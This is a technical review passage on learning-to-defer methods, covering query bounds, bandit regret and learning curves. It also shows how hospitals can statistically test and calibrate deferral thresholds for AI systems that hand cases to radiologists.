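With log-loss, S* is seldom that small. When two experts are both right, the loss before rescaling is at least 1.39, the same minimum as L_CE has when the radiologist is right. In the two-class experiments described below, each expert is always right on one class and guesses on the other. Even a router that knows the class of every case has an average loss of at least 0.95 before rescaling, so the query theorem's upper bound on the number of queries grows linearly with T.

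The factor K can also be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no limit. DeSalvo and colleagues argue that K is finite for log-loss with bounded scores if at least one expert is right on every case, which is true for two experts but can fail for three. Suppose one router gives the three experts scores of 0, 1 and −1, and another gives them 0, −1 and 1. Their losses are equal when expert 1 is the target and differ by 2 when either of the others is. If only expert 1 is right, the routers have the same total loss, so K is infinite. If the class contained only these two routers, the method would keep both indefinitely and go on querying experts 2 and 3, who are of no use. The pneumonia example led to the same kind of endless querying.

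### Ten datasets with simulated experts

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on six two-class datasets and four with 3 to 26 classes. They simulated one expert per class, who was always right on that class and guessed at random on the others. The routers were sets of 2,048 or 4,096 logistic regression models. Accuracy was about the same as with the standard method, which queries all J experts on every case. The paper says that its method reduces queries "to below 40%", but later describes the "percentage reduction" on two-class data as 35–40%.

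The 35–40% must refer to queries made, not queries saved. With two experts and at most one query per case, the method makes at most 50% of the standard number of queries, but a saving of 35–40% would leave 60–65%.

This limit also explains much of the saving. On two-class data, the method made 35–40% of the standard number of queries, so it queried an expert on 70–80% of cases. Picking one expert at random saved half the queries, and skipping cases on which the routers agreed saved only another 10 to 15 percentage points. On the other datasets, the method made less than 30% of the standard number, but the limit alone keeps that figure to at most 10% with ten experts and 4% with 26. A comparison with always querying one random expert would show how much the disagreement rule contributes, but the experiments compare the method only with full querying.

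A hospital with one radiologist would count as having two experts, the radiologist and its own program. The program's answers cost nothing, so the hospital could always include them and apply the disagreement rule to the radiologist alone.

### Learning while the system is in use

The methods above choose cases for a training set. Bandit methods instead learn while the system handles real cases, by repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, treat the fixed program and the human as two such options, with payoffs that depend on the case, and limit how many times the system can consult the human. They assume a generalised linear model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a weighted sum of the case's features. DeSalvo and colleagues consider this assumption too restrictive for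 many experts.

Guarantees for such methods limit total regret, which is the extra loss over T cases compared with a good rule that did not have to learn. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per case tends to zero, at a rate that depends partly on what the system observes.

| Method | What the system observes | Total regret | Cases for an average of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Whether the chosen action was right | T^(2/3) | 1/ε³ |
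| *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, with K confidence levels | The true answer, on deferred cases only and after a delay | √(KT) | K/ε² |
| *A Query Is Not a Commitment* | The true outcome every time, and an expert's answer if bought | √T·log T | 1/ε² |

The table leaves out constants and, in the last column, logarithms.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the experts are always right and the system has to learn how reliable a language model is at each confidence level. Because only deferred cases provide feedback, an early mistake can again become permanent. Suppose deferral is worthwhile whenever the model's accuracy is below 90%, and its true accuracy at some level is 80%. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the first five answers the experts check at that level are all correct. A system that relies on those five answers stops deferring at that level, so it gets no further feedback to correct its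 estimate.

The paper's algorithm instead estimates the model's accuracy pessimistically, using a lower confidence limit. For T = 10,000, five correct answers out of five give a limit of 0.10, and reaching 0.9 takes 109 correct answers in a row. If every level's accuracy is at least γ away from the point where deferring and answering incur the same loss, total regret is at most of order K·log(T)/γ. The loss includes the time cases wait for an expert, so the algorithm defers less when the queue is long.

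*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to change. To keep learning about all its options, the system takes a random action at case t with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half. This probability is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth, for a total of about 15,000 random actions over a million cases. Exploring less would give more weight to each random observation and make the estimates noisier. Balancing the amount of exploration against this noise leads to the T^(2/3) rate.

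A hospital would find this kind of exploration hard to justify. With two possible diagnoses and one radiologist, two thirds of the random actions are diagnoses picked without regard to the image, so about 10,000 of the million patients would get one. A hospital that eventually learns every true answer could avoid this by asking the radiologist for extra readings of randomly chosen cases, without changing anyone's diagnosis.

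The paper's faster √T rate requires the best action's normalised weight to be at least 1 − 1/√T on every case, which is a much stronger condition than near-ties being rare. The weights are the probability of each diagnosis and one minus each expert's expected cost, so an expert's normalised weight can never exceed 1/2, as with L_CE. The theorem assumes that T is at least 16, so the condition holds only if the best action is always a diagnosis. For T = 10,000, one minus the expected cost can be at most about 0.01 for any expert, so the experts must almost always be wrong. The √T rate therefore doesn't apply to any stream of cases on which deferral would be useful.

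*A Query Is Not a Commitment* lets the system learn a correction from an expert's past answers and apply it to new ones. Most deferral systems treat the expert's answer as final, so a forecaster who is always three degrees too high looks unreliable. While the correction is still poor, a useful expert can seem not worth consulting, so the algorithm allows for the correction's error when it decides whether to consult one. The √T·log T guarantee holds if fixed models can describe the best corrections and the expected losses are linear in known features.

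DeSalvo and colleagues object that low regret doesn't guarantee a good final router, because a bandit method may stick with one reliable expert and never learn finer distinctions. This is a fair objection to using the last router. But if cases come independently from one population, a hospital can instead pick one of the T successive routers at random and use it from then on. Its expected deferral regret is the average regret over the T cases, so a bound on total regret also gives a sample size for training.

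## Measured learning curves and tests on held-out cases

The theorems give upper limits on how many training cases a system needs. To find out how many real systems need, researchers train the same system on larger and larger sets of cases and plot its accuracy on held-out cases as a learning curve.

### Team accuracy against training-set size

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag measured a learning curve for CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was always right on five classes and guessed on the other five. With 2,000 training images, cross-entropy deferral reached a team accuracy of 70.12%. Their baseline, which here used two separate neural networks as confidence models, reached 62.33%. With all 50,000 images, the gap was less than a percentage point (93.4% versus 92.5%).

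The paper attributes the gap to the number of networks, since the baseline has to train two and L_CE only one. That may be part of the cause. But L_CE gave identical results with a separate network for deferral, although the paper doesn't mention trying this with less data. The appendix suggests another cause. The table describes the two systems after training on 2,000 images, and the expert's accuracy can be calculated from the other rows.

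| | L_CE | Two-network baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images deferred | 64% | 27% |
| Classifier on kept images | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| Expert on deferred images | 69% | 71% |
| Team | 70.1% | 62.3% |

The expert did about equally well on the images each system deferred, but L_CE deferred more than twice as many, so its weak classifier answered only the images that were easiest for it. Networks that fit their training images perfectly, as these did, tend to be overconfident on new ones, which may be why the baseline kept so many images it got wrong. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 images, L_CE's deferral rate fell from 74% to 29%, while the baseline's stayed between 25% and 34%.

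Mozannar and Sontag did not estimate how fast the error falls, but the end points allow a rough calculation. From 2,000 to 50,000 images, the error of the L_CE team fell from 29.9% to 6.6%, a factor of 4.5. An ideal team would make almost no errors on these images, so error and deferral regret are nearly the same. With 25 times as many cases, regret would fall by a factor of 5 at the benchmark's 1/√n rate, but only by 2.2 at the slower rate behind the 1/ε⁴ sample size. The observed drop is much closer to the benchmark rate, though two points can't establish a power law.

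The size of the error is also far below the theory's limit. For ten classes, the corrected cross-entropy bound at 50,000 cases is about 1.27, even for linear scores of bounded length, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound must hold for the least favourable population, and CIFAR-10 with this expert is a favourable one. On half of the images, the program and the expert can both be right, so it doesn't matter who answers. On the other half, the program's ideal advantage over the expert is about 0.9, so hardly any images are near-ties where the choice matters.

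A second curve from the same paper used CheXpert and the simulated radiologist who is always right on images with a support device. L_CE outperformed the baselines at every training-set size and kept improving after they had levelled off. However, the smallest training-set sizes understate how much data the method used, because Mozannar and Sontag shrank only the training set and kept the full validation set for choosing α. At 10% of the training data, they trained the network on about 18,000 images and used about 22,000 more to help tune it.

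More data does not always help. Mozannar and colleagues varied the training set from 1,000 to 7,000 cases, with ten repetitions, on the synthetic problem where training with L_CE failed to find an error-free linear team. The error with L_CE did not come close to zero at any of these sizes.

### Curves with human data

The most informative recent learning curve comes from *No Need for Learning to Defer?* by Bary, Macq and Petit (2025). They trained a multi-expert deferral system on 2,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with human labels, using five random seeds at each size. They compared it with a rule that needs no training beyond an ordinary classifier. The rule uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it defers to the person with the best record of telling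 the answers in the set apart.

The rule used 1,500 human labels per expert. Bary and colleagues estimate that the learned system needed between 11,400 and 17,700 to overtake it when training began from a pretrained classifier, and between 17,200 and 25,900 otherwise. With all 50,000 labels, the learned system was right on 99.5% to 99.6% of images and the rule on 99.2% to 99.5%. But the learned system reached this accuracy by sending every image to a person, whereas the rule deferred 49% to 64% of them.

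Each annotator in CIFAR-10H had labelled only 200 images, so Bary and colleagues simulated the human labels for training, using the annotators' observed rates of confusing one class with another. A simulated annotator is equally reliable on every image of a class, as the simple rule assumes. A learned rejector therefore could not benefit from differences in reliability within a class.

Mozannar et al. and Sun et al. tested deferral with real radiologists' decisions, but used each dataset at only one size. The smallest dataset has 324 chest X-rays, which radiologists read both with and without AI suggestions. On these images, ordinary deferral was right 92.0% of the time over 20 random splits, no better than the AI tool alone. Sun et al. suspect overfitting, but that can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy rose to 97.5% on the same images when the rejector could also send a case to a radiologist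 who saw the AI's suggestions, and this extra option should make overfitting worse because it gives the rejector more to learn. Their other results do fit overfitting. A small network given only the finding in question, and nothing about the image, also reached 97.5%. Adding image features lowered this to 94.4%, presumably because 324 images are too few to learn how to use those features.

None of these studies estimates an exponent. Bary and colleagues did fit a curve to the accuracy difference between their two systems, but they used a quadratic in log n to allow for levelling off near 100%. Testing the 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ rates would require an estimate of the lowest achievable error, because the theorems concern regret, which is the error above that minimum. For example, if the ideal team errs on 7% of cases, a system whose error falls from 10% to 8% has cut its error by a fifth but its regret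 by two thirds.

### Testing one finished rule

A hospital that has trained a system can also test it on fresh cases, which takes far less data than guaranteeing in advance that training will succeed. If the classifier and rejector are fixed, the team's mistakes on n new cases are independent yes-or-no outcomes with one unknown rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1−δ if

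n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) held-out cases are enough to estimate the team's error rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this is 4,612 cases. The number doesn't depend on the surrogate, the size of the network or the number of diagnoses. Hoeffding's inequality covers every error rate, including 50%, which is the hardest to measure, so exact binomial limits are tighter when errors are rare. For an observed team error near 5%, about 650 cases give the same margin.

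The hospital must test on cases it has not used to train the network, choose α or decide when to stop training. Otherwise, the observed error will probably be too low. The test also measures error, not regret, so a team that errs on 6% of test cases may be close to ideal or may be making twice as many mistakes as necessary.

Every test case needs a true answer, but only deferred cases need a radiologist's reading. If the rule defers 30% of images, 4,612 test cases require about 1,384 readings. To test whether the team beats the radiologist working alone, the hospital also needs readings of the other 70%, since the two can differ only on images the program keeps.

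### Choosing among several thresholds

Most systems let the hospital adjust how readily they defer, for instance by deferring when the deferral score exceeds the best answer's score by at least τ. With N candidate thresholds, the observed error of at least one is more likely to be misleading. Dividing the failure probability δ equally among them gives

n = log(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

| Candidate rules | Cases for ε = 0.02 | Cases for ε = 0.01 |
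|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,612 | 18,445 |
| 3 | 5,985 | 23,938 |
| 20 | 8,356 | 33,424 |
| 100 | 10,368 | 41,471 |
| 1,000 | 13,246 | 52,984 |

The candidates can be any rules fixed before the test, so the row for three also applies to choosing among three systems, each trained with a different surrogate. The rule with the lowest observed error has a true error within 2ε of the best candidate's. The hospital therefore needs 41,471 cases (last column) to choose a threshold whose error is within 0.02 of the best of 100.

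Comparing thresholds takes more human labels. Lowering τ adds cases to those already deferred, so the hospital needs a human reading of every case that the lowest candidate defers. If the candidates defer between 10% and 60% of images, the hospital needs readings for 60% of the test set. All the candidates defer the same 10%, so readings of those images affect every candidate's error equally and help to measure the error but not to rank the thresholds.

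Published experiments often use much less data. Mozannar and colleagues split their datasets 70-10-20 for training, validation and testing, and chose the threshold for one version of L_RS on the validation part. COMPASS has about 1,000 defendants, so its validation part has about 100. With 100 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 13.6 percentage points even for a single threshold.

### Published methods for setting a threshold

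Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how a threshold that looks good on a small sample can fail. Their system uses language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. It starts with a cheap model, moves to stronger ones if the cheap one isn't confident, and abstains if none is confident. They wanted at least 90% of the judgements it gives to agree with the human majority.

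The most permissive threshold that meets this target on 500 calibration cases often misses it on new cases. The observed agreement at that threshold is usually just above the target, so the true agreement is about as likely to be below it as above. Over 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, GPT-4 with a threshold chosen this way met the target in only 47.5% of runs. Jung and colleagues instead required an upper confidence limit on disagreement to stay below 10%, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. Their system met the target in 90.8% of runs and judged 55.7% of the pairs, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4. They also used 500 calibration cases for a second dataset and 392 for a third.

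Their procedure builds on *Learn then Test* (2021), which works for any error rate and any finite set of thresholds:

1. For each threshold, suppose that its true error rate is at least the permitted limit α.
2. Compute how unlikely the calibration result would then be. In the Hoeffding version that *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out, an observed error rate q below α on m cases has a p-value of exp(−2m(α − q)²).
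3. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests, and use any of them.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 calibration cases and 50 thresholds, and wants a team error below 10% with 95% confidence. If it divides the 5% risk of a wrong acceptance equally among the thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.001, so a threshold passes only if its observed error is 4.1% or less. Fixed-sequence testing, the version that Jung and colleagues use, is less strict. The hospital orders the thresholds before looking at the data, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The highest observed error that passes rises to 6.1%, or about 8% with an exact binomial test. No further correction is needed, because the hospital can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most 5%.

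*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds even if the error doesn't consistently rise or fall along the sequence. This matters for deferral because team error can fall and then rise as the system defers more. The order still affects whether the search finds a threshold. If the search starts by deferring every case and the radiologist alone errs on 12%, it will probably stop at once, even if a threshold in the middle would have met the limit.

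Conformal risk control is simpler but requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, states the rule as choosing the least cautious threshold for which (total loss on n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α. Team error violates the requirement because deferring raises the loss from 0 to 1 when the program is right and the radiologist is wrong. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) shows that the chosen threshold is stable, which lets it handle a different loss that also violates the requirement.

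A hospital can avoid the problem by counting only the cases that the program keeps and gets wrong. With 500 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, it would choose the threshold that defers the fewest cases while leaving at most 24 of these errors. This requires no human labels, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the radiologist's errors. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular hospital's threshold may let the program make such errors in more than 5% of cases.

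Other methods limit the error rate only among the cases the system keeps. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for models that state their confidence and defer to a human when it is low. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does it for image classifiers, with 250, 500 or 1,000 calibration images. These sets are too small to certify very low error rates. Even if a classifier makes no mistakes on 250 accepted images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1.2% for a single threshold.

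In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), an AI model labels the cases it is sure about, experts label the rest, and the method limits the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. But it treats the experts' labels as correct. If the method guarantees at most 2% disagreement with a radiologist who errs on 5% of images, the true error could be as high as 7%. When the expert is fallible, the hospital needs to test the combined error of the human and AI against correct answers from another source.

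### What breaks the guarantee

All these methods assume that the calibration cases resemble future cases, including how the human handles them. Ramgolam and colleagues note that much of the research on deferral assumes the same human in training and in use. Suppose the system defers 30% of images to a radiologist who is right on 95% of them. If a replacement is right on 85%, team error rises by 0.03, which is more than the test's margin of 0.02. The hospital then has to test the system again even though the system has not changed, but only the deferred cases need new readings.

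Experts' reliability also varies within a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A test with readings from the whole day can certify the average error for the day, but not the error in the late morning. A test with readings only from the early morning can't certify either of these errors.

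Mou and colleagues gave the rejector information about time. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated annotator whose accuracy declined over a session as one real annotator's had, standard deferral was right on 90.38% of images. A version with a separate deferral output for each of 50 time steps reached 93.83%, averaged over five seeds. When they replayed that annotator's 200 real answers, a related version gained 3.8 points over standard deferral, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 6.0. However, the separate outputs divide up the 45,000 training images, so each was trained on only 900.

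A change in case mix can break the guarantee even if everyone performs as before on each kind of case. Suppose the team errs on 2% of easy images and 12% of hard ones. If 20% of images are hard, the overall error is 4%. If a new referral policy raises that share to 50%, the overall error rises to 7%. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on texts from some language models and tested it on texts from others, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. This result is encouraging for their application, but no theorem guarantees that it will hold in others.

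The deferral system can change how the human behaves. Researchers usually collect human labels by showing people all kinds of cases, but once the system is in use, a radiologist sees only the deferred images, which are likely to be harder and may contain far more disease. The radiologist might read them more carefully, tire sooner, or come to expect an abnormality in every image. The experiments of Mou and colleagues don't cover this because their simulated experts' accuracy depends only on time, though they mention that fatigue may depend on how difficult the cases are.

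A comparison of thresholds is especially prone to this problem, because the radiologist reads one set of test images while each threshold would defer a different set. The hospital can use those readings to choose a threshold and then confirm it on fresh cases, sending the radiologist only the cases the chosen rule defers, in the order they would arrive in practice. If the rule defers 30% of cases, this takes 1,384 readings, the same number as before, but collected under realistic conditions.

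Systems need continued checks because cases can change after testing. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), experts review a random sample of cases, and the method controls the long-run error of the automatic labels even if the stream of cases shifts arbitrarily. Random checks can be slow to reveal a change. If a hospital checks 5% of the images its program does not defer, it needs about 370 checks to distinguish an error rate of 8% from the usual 4% with 95% reliability. By then, the program has handled about 7,400 images without deferring.
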